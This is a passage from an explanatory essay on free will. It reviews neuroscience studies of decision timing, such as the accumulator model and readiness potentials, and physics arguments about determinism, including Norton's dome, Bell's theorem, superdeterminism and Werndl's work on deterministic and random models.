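We can work out roughly how. Take all the moments when x equals θ, and let s be the number of seconds before such a moment. Writing m for I/k, the average level of activity at that earlier time is

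m + (θ − m)e^(−ks)

If k is 0.5 per second, the average is 14% of the way from m to θ four seconds before, 37% two seconds before and 61% one second before. If we count only the first time activity reaches the threshold, the end of the ramp is steeper, but the average still rises gradually.

So averaging produces a smooth ramp even though no single run has to look like one and nothing special happens when the ramp begins. The same would happen if we averaged a river's level over the days before each of its floods. The average would climb for days, but that wouldn't mean the river was bound to flood from the day the climb began, because the average leaves out the many times the river rose just as much and then fell without flooding.

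Similarly, an upward drift in brain activity half a second before a movement need not be an unconscious decision to move, because the activity could have drifted back down. On this account, the decision is better identified with the moment the activity crosses the threshold. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts that moment about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they felt the urge.

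*Free Will and Neuroscience* also describes a new prediction from the model. The researchers sometimes interrupted participants with a sound and asked them to press the button as soon as they heard it. If activity is always drifting up and down, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that starts well before the sound, even though the participants couldn't have known it was coming. The researchers found this pattern.

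A sceptic might reply that this makes things worse, because if random fluctuations determine when I move, I don't seem to be deciding anything. But Libet's participants had consciously agreed to move at some point, and the experimenters had told them not to plan when. If you deliberately leave the timing to chance, you don't lose control when chance determines it. The sceptic's objection would be stronger if fluctuations also determined important decisions, such as whether to marry.

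The model is therefore a good reason not to infer an early unconscious decision from the ramp. It doesn't show that the feeling of wanting to move causes anything, because crossing the threshold could cause both the feeling and the movement.

### Later tests

Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, tried to give people a reason to act. Participants waited for something to appear on a screen and could skip ahead if they got tired of waiting. In other trials, the researchers told them when to skip. Recordings of brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this decrease was greater when participants chose for themselves to skip.

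The basic accumulator model doesn't predict this difference. The researchers could reproduce it by assuming that the noise decreases before a self-initiated action. That suggests some consistent preparation precedes such actions, so the ramp may not be merely a by-product of averaging.

The original model generates noise by drawing a new random number at each step. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) instead uses noise that is correlated over time, as real noise in the nervous system is, so that a high value tends to follow another high value. The input to the accumulator then contains slow drifts before any accumulation takes place. This may also help explain build-ups that last several seconds, such as those that *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports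 in both sensory and motor areas.

A study from 2026 suggests that accumulation doesn't fully explain difficult choices. Researchers from two University of California campuses had people play a video game in which they chose whether to go down corridors containing treasure and bombs. The six players were patients who already had electrodes deep in their brains, according to 千龙网's *面对选择，大脑是如何拍板的* (2026), a Chinese news report. One small region just above the eyes became more active before they took a risk, and a neighbouring region before they avoided one.

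When a corridor held only treasure, the signal for going ahead prevailed almost at once. When the choice was hard, the two signals alternated several times before one prevailed, rather than one rising steadily. The researchers could predict what a player would do before the player did it. UCSF's *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It’s Made* (2026) emphasises this in its headline, but it isn't very surprising that brain activity during deliberation predicts the action, since we would expect deliberation to affect the result.

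Schurger, Roskies and Maoz wrote in 2025 that many neuroscientists, including some who had once argued against free will, now accept that the evidence against it is dubious. They don't claim neuroscience has shown that people have free will. They think evidence against conscious free will would have to show clearly that people settle on decisions, preferably important ones, without being aware of doing so. More researchers are now recording from electrodes inside the brain, which gives them a better chance of finding such evidence if it exists.

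### Is the noise really random?

The accumulator model contains a random term, and some libertarians might hope that this is the indeterminism they need. The brain does appear to contain a lot of randomness. Neurons send signals by letting charged particles through pores called ion channels. A single channel opens and closes at irregular intervals, even when nothing around it seems to change. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass the signal on.

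Some of what looks like small-scale noise in a living brain is probably input that researchers haven't measured. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons from a rat's cortex. The neurons fired at nearly the same times on each repetition, to within about a millisecond. When they received a constant current instead, the timing drifted from one repetition to the next. So a neuron can be quite reliable when its input changes sharply.

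When scientists call an ion channel random, they usually mean that probabilities describe its behaviour well. That would be true even if something determined exactly when the channel opened. Water molecules constantly knock the channel about, and nobody can track them all, so it would still appear to open at random even if those molecules obeyed deterministic laws.

To run the accumulator model, researchers normally get the values of its noise term, ξ, from a computer's random number generator, which is a deterministic program. The numbers look random, but anyone who knew the program's starting value could work them all out in advance. The model would fit the brain recordings equally well if the numbers were truly random, so a good fit is no evidence that anything in the brain is undetermined.

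This also doesn't make it likely that the brain is deterministic. If fundamental physics involves chance, some of it might reach ion channels and synapses, and a brain close to a threshold could turn a tiny difference into an action. But we can't tell from recordings of irregular activity whether this happens. We would need to know where the irregularity comes from, which depends on the laws of physics.

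### What a test of torn decisions would need

Balaguer thinks the important question about free will concerns "the causal histories of certain neural events" (quoted in Campbell). He means torn decisions such as Ralph's, in which the tied options must have roughly even chances and only Ralph's conscious reasons and thoughts may settle the choice.

None of the famous experiments tests this. People pressing a left or right button don't usually have different reasons for the two options, so they are more like the donkey between identical piles of hay. The hard choices between charities come closer, since someone might have good but different reasons for supporting each. A proper test would have to do several things:

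- **Find torn decisions.** Participants would have to say, without being prompted into it, that they had reasons on both sides and hadn't resolved the conflict.
- **Locate the moment of choice.** Researchers would need something better than Libet's clock to separate the decision from whatever came before it. Activity that is part of the decision can't count as an outside influence on it.
- **Measure earlier influences.** They would have to look for unconscious activity, or anything else besides the person's conscious reasons, that makes one option more likely.
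- **Estimate the remaining chances.** They would have to work out how likely each option was given *everything* about the person and the world just before the choice.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. To measure the probability that Ralph accepts the job, we would ideally put him back in exactly the same state many times, which only God can do in van Inwagen's story. Asking Ralph repeatedly doesn't help, because he remembers what he said last time. Pooling many people's decisions doesn't help either. If half of them accept, each might have had an even chance of accepting, or half might have been certain to accept and half certain to refuse.

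Predictions could still count against Balaguer. If an option has a 50% chance given the complete state of the world, no prediction method based on that state can be right more than half the time in the long run. So if researchers could predict torn decisions with 90% accuracy just before people made them, the options couldn't usually have had even chances. If the brain activity used to make the predictions was also separate from the person's conscious reasons, that activity must have either influenced the choice or reflected whatever did. A success rate of 60% would suggest a smaller departure from the even chances Balaguer requires.

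We would learn much less from failing to predict torn decisions. The relevant influence might be in cells nobody recorded from, or in a pattern nobody looked for. So neuroscience alone could give strong evidence that torn decisions *aren't* undetermined in Balaguer's way, but it is hard to see how it could give equally strong evidence that they are. The best case that they are would probably combine a detailed theory of how brains make decisions with independent evidence that some step in the process involves real chance.

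### Free and forced balloons

In November 2026, the Russian health magazine ZDR ran an article headlined *Мозг не видит разницы между свободным и вынужденным выбором* ("The brain doesn't see the difference between free and forced choice"). It was based on a study by Fong and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 49 adults choosing coloured balloons for an imaginary party. In "voluntary" trials, participants saw two colours and picked the one they liked. In "forced" trials, they saw only one colour and had to take it. In both, they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and indicated the colour afterwards.

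People took 1.10 seconds on average when they had a choice and 0.86 when they did not. But in both kinds of trial, a signal near the back of the head rose to about the same level just before the key press, and it rose faster when people decided faster. A signal related to preparing the hand behaved in much the same way. The researchers take this to mean that the brain gathers evidence up to a threshold whether the evidence comes from a person's preferences or from the screen.

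A third signal, a version of the readiness potential measured over the left side of the brain, fitted this pattern less well. It seemed to start at a fixed time before the key press, however long the decision took. Fong and colleagues think it may reflect the release of the movement rather than the decision. If so, it would be even weaker evidence that people decide unconsciously, but the measure differs enough from Libet's that the result may not apply to his.

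The researchers define a voluntary decision as a choice between two available options that has no externally specified or objectively correct answer. This definition concerns the task and leaves open whether participants could have chosen differently given the same past and laws of nature, whether they were the source of their preferences, and whether they were conscious of deciding before the key press. Both sides of the debate about determinism can accept that people make voluntary decisions in this sense.

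The results shouldn't trouble compatibilists. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint probably weighs up the situation using much the same parts of the brain as someone who gives money to charity. In Ayer's view, the robbery victim is unfree because of the gun. Fong and colleagues suggest in Scientific American's *New study shows how the brain weighs evidence to make decisions* that it is better to ask what it means for a choice to be yours than whether our choices are truly free. They answer that the evidence the brain weighs comes from your preferences, goals and experiences. This is close to a compatibilist account of freedom, but the recordings don't establish it. Pereboom could accept all the recordings and point out that Professor Plum's preferences were his too.

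### Verschure's six measurements

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist, proposed a much more ambitious measure the same month. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, argues that free will is a set of abilities that evolved because animals had to deal with other animals whose intentions they couldn't see. Simple laboratory tasks miss it, he thinks, because experimenters design them to suppress the very variation that freedom needs. He breaks it down into six capacities, which come in degrees:

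- **Active decoupling:** running through possibilities in the mind separately from what is happening now.
- **Endogenous drive:** acting from one's own needs, not just responding to outside signals.
- **Leeway:** coming up with more than one possible course of action.
- **Normative self-governance:** holding back an impulse because of norms one has taken on.
- **Diachronic integrity:** sticking to goals and commitments over time.
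- **Experiential ownership:** telling one's own actions apart from things other people or events brought about.

A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (Verschure, 2026), turns these capacities into a test for people, animals and machines. It gives each capacity a mathematical measure, a way of disturbing it and a result that would refute the theory. A system passes only if its internal workings change in the predicted way before its behaviour does. This is supposed to distinguish a system that has a capacity from one that only imitates it, which matters because Verschure wants regulators to be able to use the test on AI.

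Verschure, too, holds that freedom comes in degrees. An act is free to the extent that it results from the agent's own process of generating possible actions, comparing them and committing to one. By this standard, Allison stays in freely to the extent that she considered going out, compared the options in light of her own needs and norms, and stayed in as a result.

Verschure says that this dissolves the conflict between determinism and libertarian freedom, but he seems instead to have chosen a kind of freedom that determinism doesn't threaten. His measure of leeway counts the options an agent generates and makes available for selection. A deterministic system could generate ten options even if its state and the laws of nature guaranteed that it would select the fourth. Van Inwagen would say that such a system is unable to do otherwise, even though it generates alternatives.

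Verschure openly revises the concept, and measuring these capacities is worthwhile. If the tests work, they could, for instance, help a court decide whether a defendant was able to control himself. But in the case where Professor Plum's community trained him to be selfish, he could probably do well on tests of all six capacities. Pereboom would still say that Plum doesn't deserve to suffer for the murder, and a higher score wouldn't give Pereboom a reason to change his mind.

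## What physics could show

Recordings of irregular brain activity can't show whether any of it is truly random, because that depends on whether the laws of physics are deterministic. That question is still open, since Newton's laws are not quite deterministic and quantum mechanics may be deterministic. Many people believe that physicists settled it a century ago, when they replaced Newton's laws with quantum mechanics, because they think of the older laws as deterministic and the newer ones as probabilistic.

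### A ball on a dome

The philosopher of science John Norton found a simple case in which Newton's laws don't fix what happens next. As Norton explains in *The Dome*, a point-like ball sits at rest on top of a frictionless dome. The dome has a special shape, so that at a distance r from the top (measured along the surface) the outward force on the ball is √r in suitable units. Newton's second law then requires that

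d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is that r is always 0, so the ball stays at the top forever. But for any time T there is another solution, in which r is 0 until T and (t − T)⁴/144 after that. The ball then rests at the top until T and slides off, although nothing has pushed it. The laws don't determine when the ball moves or in which direction, and they don't give probabilities for the possible times.

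This is easier to believe if you imagine rolling the ball up from the rim at exactly the speed that makes it stop at the top. Newton's laws allow the same motion to happen in reverse, and in reverse the ball rests at the top and then rolls off. (The trick fails on a hemisphere, because the ball would take forever to reach the top.)

Some philosophers, including David Malament, doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. Norton (2008) rejects complaints that the example is "unphysical" or idealises too much. Real domes are made of atoms and are never perfectly smooth, so the example is not evidence of chance in our world. But it shows that determinism does not follow from Newton's laws without extra assumptions.

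The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism gives other examples of how determinism can fail. In 1992 Zhihong Xia showed that gravity among five objects could fling one of them infinitely far away in a finite time. In reverse, an object would arrive from infinity, and nothing in the earlier state of the world could be used to predict it. Special relativity rules this out because nothing can travel faster than light, but determinism can also fail in general relativity, for example inside black holes in some models.

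### Different theories, same experiments

In quantum mechanics, physicists describe a system with a wavefunction, which they use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, explain that the wavefunction obeys two laws in the textbook version. Between measurements, the wavefunction changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. During a measurement, it jumps at random to a state that matches one of the possible results. Physicists call this jump "collapse", and all the chance in this version of the theory comes from it.

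The textbook version of quantum mechanics doesn't explain exactly what counts as a measurement. The main alternatives avoid this problem in different ways, and some are deterministic and others are not.

Spontaneous-collapse theories modify the Schrödinger equation so that wavefunctions occasionally collapse at random, without needing a measurement to cause the collapse. If one of these theories is right, determinism is false.

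In the de Broglie-Bohm theory, the wavefunction never collapses. Particles have exact positions at all times, and the wavefunction guides them according to a second deterministic law. Probabilities only reflect our ignorance of where the particles are, as with a roulette wheel. If the particles start out with a certain statistical distribution, the theory makes the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics. We can never find out the exact positions, because our instruments are subject to the same statistics as whatever they measure. So if this theory is true, the past fixes exactly when a radium atom will decay, but nobody can predict when that will be.

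Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, from 1957, also has no collapse. If a measurement has two possible results, both happen, in separate branches of the universe. The universe as a whole is deterministic, but each observer sees only one result and couldn't have predicted which.

Suppose a quantum event in Allison's brain settles whether she gets off the sofa to walk her dog. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the past and the laws of nature guarantee that one future version of her walks the dog and another stays in. Libertarians want Allison to settle which action happens instead of the other, and she doesn't do that if both happen, even though either action can follow from her history, which may sound like the ability to do otherwise.

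These theories are not equally well developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wallace argues that nobody has yet extended Bohm's theory to cover all of modern particle physics. One attempt, by the physicist John Bell, reintroduces chance. Spontaneous-collapse theories predict slight departures from the Schrödinger equation, but *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports that experimenters have found no evidence of them. Finding such departures would be the most direct evidence against determinism that physicists could hope for.

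Gibney's article reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature*, and Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results. *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a conference. More than 1,100 replied, mostly physicists. The table shows how many favoured each of the five main approaches.

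| Approach | Share | Is the world deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen (the textbook approach, on which unobserved particles lack definite properties) | 36% | No, as people usually understand it |
| Epistemic (the wavefunction represents only information) | 17% | Often no commitment |
| Many-worlds | 15% | Yes, as a whole |
| De Broglie-Bohm | 7% | Yes |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | No |

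Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful in some circumstances. Among those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum theory, only 20% chose Copenhagen. These figures are also a poor guide to physicists' views on determinism, since someone who thinks the wavefunction represents only information may have no view about what lies behind it. Three quarters of respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually.

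### Bell's theorem

Einstein hoped that physicists would find a deterministic theory underneath quantum mechanics. In 1964 Bell proved that no theory can match the predictions of quantum mechanics while satisfying certain assumptions. Determinism doesn't have to be one of them, so his proof doesn't rule out a deterministic theory, though people often say it does.

John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt devised a version of the theorem that is easy to test. It uses a quantity called CHSH, after their initials. Suppose a source sends out pairs of photons, with one photon from each pair going to Nina and the other to Bob, who is far from her. Nina sets a polarising filter at one of two angles, a or a′, and writes down +1 if her photon gets through and −1 if it doesn't. Bob does the same with angles b and b′.

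After many pairs, they take the ones they measured at a and b, multiply the two results for each pair, and average the products. Call this average E(a, b). It is +1 if their results always agree and −1 if they never do. They do the same for the other three combinations of angles and calculate

S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

Suppose each pair of photons already has a fixed result for every angle. Call these A and A′ for Nina's two angles and B and B′ for Bob's, each of them +1 or −1. For any one pair, the four products combine to give

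AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Either way the total is +2 or −2, so S, the average over many pairs, can't be more than 2.

In quantum mechanics, S can exceed 2. For suitable pairs of photons, the average product is the cosine of twice the angle between the filters. If Nina uses 45° for a and 0° for a′, and Bob uses 22.5° for b and 67.5° for b′, the first three averages are each about 0.71 and the last is about −0.71. S is then 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that quantum mechanics allows. Experimenters have repeatedly found values above 2. In 2015, for example, Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft measured about 2.4 using electrons 1.3 kilometres apart.

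So at least one assumption behind the limit of 2 must be false. One of these assumptions is locality, which here means that Nina's result doesn't depend on the angle Bob chooses. If it did, A might have different values in AB and AB′.

Another assumption is measurement independence. Nina and Bob can measure each pair at only one combination of angles, so the four averages come from four different groups of pairs. Measurement independence means that each group is representative of all the pairs. If λ is the hidden state of a pair and ρ(λ) is how common that state is, the assumption is that ρ(λ | a, b) = ρ(λ), and likewise for the other three combinations of angles.

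The calculation began with fixed results, but it also works without them. If each photon has only a certain chance of getting through, which depends on the hidden state and on the nearest filter, we can replace A, A′, B and B′ with average results between −1 and +1. The total still can't be more than 2. The experiments therefore don't refute determinism, and giving it up doesn't help anyone who wants to keep the other assumptions.

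Bohm's theory is deterministic, and it correctly predicts values above 2 because it is not local, meaning that the angle of Bob's filter can instantly affect what happens to Nina's photon. The limit does not apply to many-worlds either, because in that theory a measurement can have more than one result. The experiments therefore rule out a combination of assumptions, not determinism on its own.

### Superdeterminism

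Some physicists want to keep locality and give up measurement independence instead, a view called superdeterminism. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) explains it as a failure of random sampling. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose, because it had mostly asked wealthy people. A better sample would have fixed this, but if superdeterminism is true, the photons that Nina measures at one angle differ from those she measures at another, however carefully she randomises her choices.

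Ordinary determinism doesn't imply that the measurement angles in a Bell experiment are correlated with the photons' hidden states. Experimenters have used computer programs, and even light from distant quasars, to set the angles. In a deterministic world these settings all have causes, but there is no obvious reason why those causes should produce such a correlation. Bell expected any serious deterministic theory to allow settings that were random enough for his purposes.

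*The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) applies the term "superdeterminism" only to deterministic theories, while Waegell and McQueen also apply it to theories that involve chance, if extraordinary luck or special laws keep making the samples unrepresentative.

The main objection to superdeterminism is that we couldn't trust any experiment if random samples might be systematically misleading. If every mouse that breathes cigarette smoke in a laboratory gets cancer, we infer that smoke causes cancer in mice, but perhaps the experimenters always pick mice that were going to get it anyway. Superdeterminists can reply that the problem arises only in quantum experiments like Bell's. Waegell and McQueen agree that it is logically possible for the same coin tosses to produce fair groups in a drug trial and unrepresentative groups of photons. But they think superdeterminists need to explain the exception,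 and they call the approach "pre-scientific".

Bell wrote that in a superdeterministic theory the apparent free will of experimenters would be an illusion. Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan replied in 2023 that superdeterminism is just determinism with unusual initial conditions, so it gives compatibilists no further reason to doubt free will.

Waegell and McQueen disagree. Suppose Nina and Bob measure a batch of photons with their filters at 0° and 30°. In an ordinary deterministic world, they could have measured the same batch at 30° and 60° if they had chosen to. In some superdeterministic worlds, choosing those angles would have given them a different batch. So they were never able to measure the original photons at 30° and 60°, though they would have said they could. On the conditional account of "could have", and on Vihvelin's dispositional account, they therefore lack a freedom that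 people in other deterministic worlds have. On Frankfurt's account they don't, because he requires only that they act on desires they want to act on.

This shows that not all compatibilists can dismiss the question, but the lost freedom seems very minor. Someone may be unable to photograph a certain bird because it always flies away when she raises her camera. She has lost an opportunity, but we wouldn't normally say she has less free will than other people. Nina can still choose any angle she likes, for her own reasons, and deserves no less credit for her work.

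### Palmer's deterministic model of free will

The physicist Tim Palmer thinks measurement independence can fail without anyone losing free will. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) starts with the idea that tiny causes can quickly have large effects. Palmer estimates that an uncertainty of 10⁻³⁵ metres in a billiard ball's position would make its direction completely uncertain after about 16 collisions. This distance, the Planck length, is roughly where current physics stops working.

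Palmer proposes that details smaller than the Planck length don't exist from the beginning of the universe but come into play "just in time", when something larger depends on them. He illustrates this with a row of digits that shifts at each step, losing a digit at one end and gaining one from below the Planck length at the other. A deterministic rule moves the digits, but the new ones weren't fixed at the Big Bang.

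In Palmer's account of decisions, past experience sets the probability of each option, and the new digits settle which one a person takes. Someone who has concluded 40% of the time that she should accept a job abroad will have a 40% chance of accepting when she has to decide. He thinks this is often better than always choosing the option that looks best, because it stops people from being too cautious or thinking forever.

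Palmer then applies the model to quantum experiments. In his version of quantum mechanics, certain quantities have to be rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). An experimenter who measured a particle one way could have measured it another way, but a theorem about rational numbers implies that the particle's hidden state would then have been different. Measurement independence therefore fails, but according to Palmer the experimenter was free to choose either measurement.

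Waegell and McQueen argue that if the hidden state in an earlier version of his theory depends on the experimenter's free choice, that state is more like a result of the measurement than something that existed beforehand. In that case, the theory may not violate measurement independence, and it isn't local.

Palmer has also probably not reconciled free will with determinism as philosophers understand it. If the earlier state of the world and the laws fix the new digits, then they also fix whether she takes the job, and the consequence argument still applies. If they don't fix the digits, the model is indeterministic, even though its rule for moving the digits is deterministic, and Palmer has to answer the luck objection like any libertarian.

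He suggests that a killer is responsible if the probability that he would shoot was well below 1, because that shows he considered reasons not to shoot. This account also has an odd consequence, since someone who was certain to shoot because he wholeheartedly wanted to would seem less responsible than someone who hesitated.

### The free will theorem

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published a result they called the free will theorem. Roughly, if experimenters have a certain kind of freedom, then so do the particles they measure. It relies on three claims about physics:

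- If someone measures the square of a certain kind of particle's spin in three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and a 0, in some order.
- Pairs of these particles can be prepared so that two distant experimenters who measure the same direction always get the same result.
- No information travels faster than some finite speed.

Suppose the experimenters freely choose which directions to measure, but the past fixes how the particles will respond. Since information can't travel fast enough between the experimenters, neither particle's response can depend on the other experimenter's choice. The two particles must also give the same result when measured in the same direction. So each direction must have its own fixed result, whichever other directions someone measures with it, and every set of three perpendicular directions must contain exactly one 0. But Kochen and Ernst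 Specker proved in 1967 that nobody can assign 1s and 0s to all directions in this way. So if the experimenters choose freely, the past doesn't fix the particles' responses.

In their free will theorem, Conway and Kochen call a choice or response "free" if it is not a function of the past. The theorem assumes that experimenters have this kind of freedom, so it can't refute determinists, who deny that they do. Supporters of Bohm's theory can also reject the assumption that distant measurements don't affect each other.

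A particle that is free in this sense has no reasons for its response and no control over it. Most libertarians think free will requires people to be undetermined in something like this way, but none think this is enough. Compatibilists don't think free will requires it.

Bell's theorem requires only that the experimenters' choices be statistically independent of whatever they are measuring, and a deterministic computer program could provide that. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, argues that the standard a theory must meet to avoid superdeterminism defines what "freedom" means here. By that standard, a coin toss could count as a free choice. So when physicists discuss free choice in these experiments, they may not be discussing what philosophers disagree about.

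### A deterministic coin

Chance and determinism can also look exactly alike. One example is the baker's map, a mathematical system that works like kneading dough. Each step stretches a square with sides 1 unit long to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. A point (x, y) in the square moves to (2x, y/2) if x is less than ½, and to (2x − 1, (y + 1)/2) otherwise.

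| Step | x | y | Half of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.500 | Left |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.250 | Right |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.625 | Left |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.313 | Right |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.656 | Right |

The starting point determines everything that follows. But suppose you can see only whether the point is in the left or right half. The first binary digit of x is 0 when the point is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right. Each step removes that digit and moves the others up one place, so your record of lefts and rights lists the binary digits of the starting value of x in order.

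Each possible record of n steps corresponds to a vertical strip of the square that is 1/2ⁿ wide. If the point is equally likely to start anywhere in the square, all these records are equally likely, like the possible sequences of n tosses of a fair coin. No statistical test of the record could show whether it came from the map or from a truly random coin.

In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009), Werndl proves that many deterministic systems have a random counterpart with the same predictions, and that every random process of the usual kind has a deterministic counterpart. We could construct the deterministic counterpart by treating a complete list of outcomes as part of the system's hidden state, with a deterministic law that gives the next outcome on the list each time.

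Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* uses the temperature in London as a more realistic example. A simple deterministic equation can produce the same nine-day record as a random model in which each of eight temperatures leads to one of two others with equal probability. This equation, like several systems that obey Newton's laws, has a matching random model at any level of observational precision short of perfect. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had hoped to tell the two kinds of model apart by how much new information they generate, but many Newtonian systems turned out to generate information just as random ones do.

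### Can anyone test determinism?

The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from results like these that observations can't refute either determinism or indeterminism, but John Winnie disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an idealised billiard table that has a curved obstacle on it. The ball's recorded positions look random if you note which quarter of the table it is in every 30 seconds, but not if you divide the table into 2-centimetre squares and look ten times a second.

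Werndl agrees that we could eventually decide between a deterministic and an indeterministic model if we could keep making our observations more precise without limit. With the baker's map, for example, if you can see that x is between ¼ and ½, you know the point will be in the right half at the next step. But our instruments have limits, and both models may fit everything we can currently observe. If Bohm's theory is right, some of these limits are permanent, because nobody can ever measure the particles' exact positions.

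*Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) reports Werndl's suggestion that wider theory and indirect evidence may favour one model even when the observations themselves can't. For instance, we have good reason to think that ordinary coin tosses are close to deterministic, because the laws of mechanics work well for other moving objects and coins land the same way when researchers control the toss precisely enough. Simplicity also counts, because a law that just reads outcomes from an endless list fits any data but explains nothing and is as complicated as the list.

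Determinism can be tested to some extent, but no single experiment is likely to settle it, and considerations like simplicity may favor different theories. Many-worlds has very simple laws but requires an enormous number of universes. Bohm's theory needs only one universe but adds hidden positions and an extra law. Physicists who agree about every experiment might reasonably disagree about which drawback is worse.

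### What each verdict would change

Suppose physicists did find convincing evidence one way or the other. The consequences for the main positions would be quite uneven:

| Position | If determinism is true | If determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarianism | Its supporters must give up free will or incompatibilism | It could be true, if the indeterminism is in the right place |
| Hard determinism | Its factual premise is true, but it still needs incompatibilism | It fails, unless human choices are still determined |
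| Compatibilism | Nothing changes | Nothing changes, unless chance undermines control |
| Hard incompatibilism | Nothing changes | Nothing changes, if the only indeterminism is the kind physics describes |
| Impossibilism | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

Hard determinists can't currently take determinism for granted. Balaguer argues in The MIT Press Reader's *Why the Classical Argument Against Free Will Is a Failure* that the traditional argument against free will fails for this reason. Sceptics can still argue that our *decisions* are determined, however particles behave, and physicists could refute this only by showing that quantum chance affects decisions. Physicists couldn't refute the luck objection, because it is about what control requires.

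Physics might give compatibilists some help even if determinism is true, because determinism works in both directions in time: the later state of the world also fixes the earlier one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hoefer, Jenann Ismael and Barry Loewer argue in different ways that the past therefore has no special power over what we do. If Allison's choice this evening helps fix what happened this morning, it is less obvious that this morning's events control her choice. But an incompatibilist can reply that she still can't do anything about what happened before she was born.

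Libertarian free will requires chance to play a part in choices, not just in events like the decay of a radium atom. For Ralph's decision about the job to be free in this sense, an undetermined event in his brain would have to affect the decision, not just add noise that averages out across millions of neurons. Allori and Bricmont point out that even then, removing the argument from determinism wouldn't show that people act freely.
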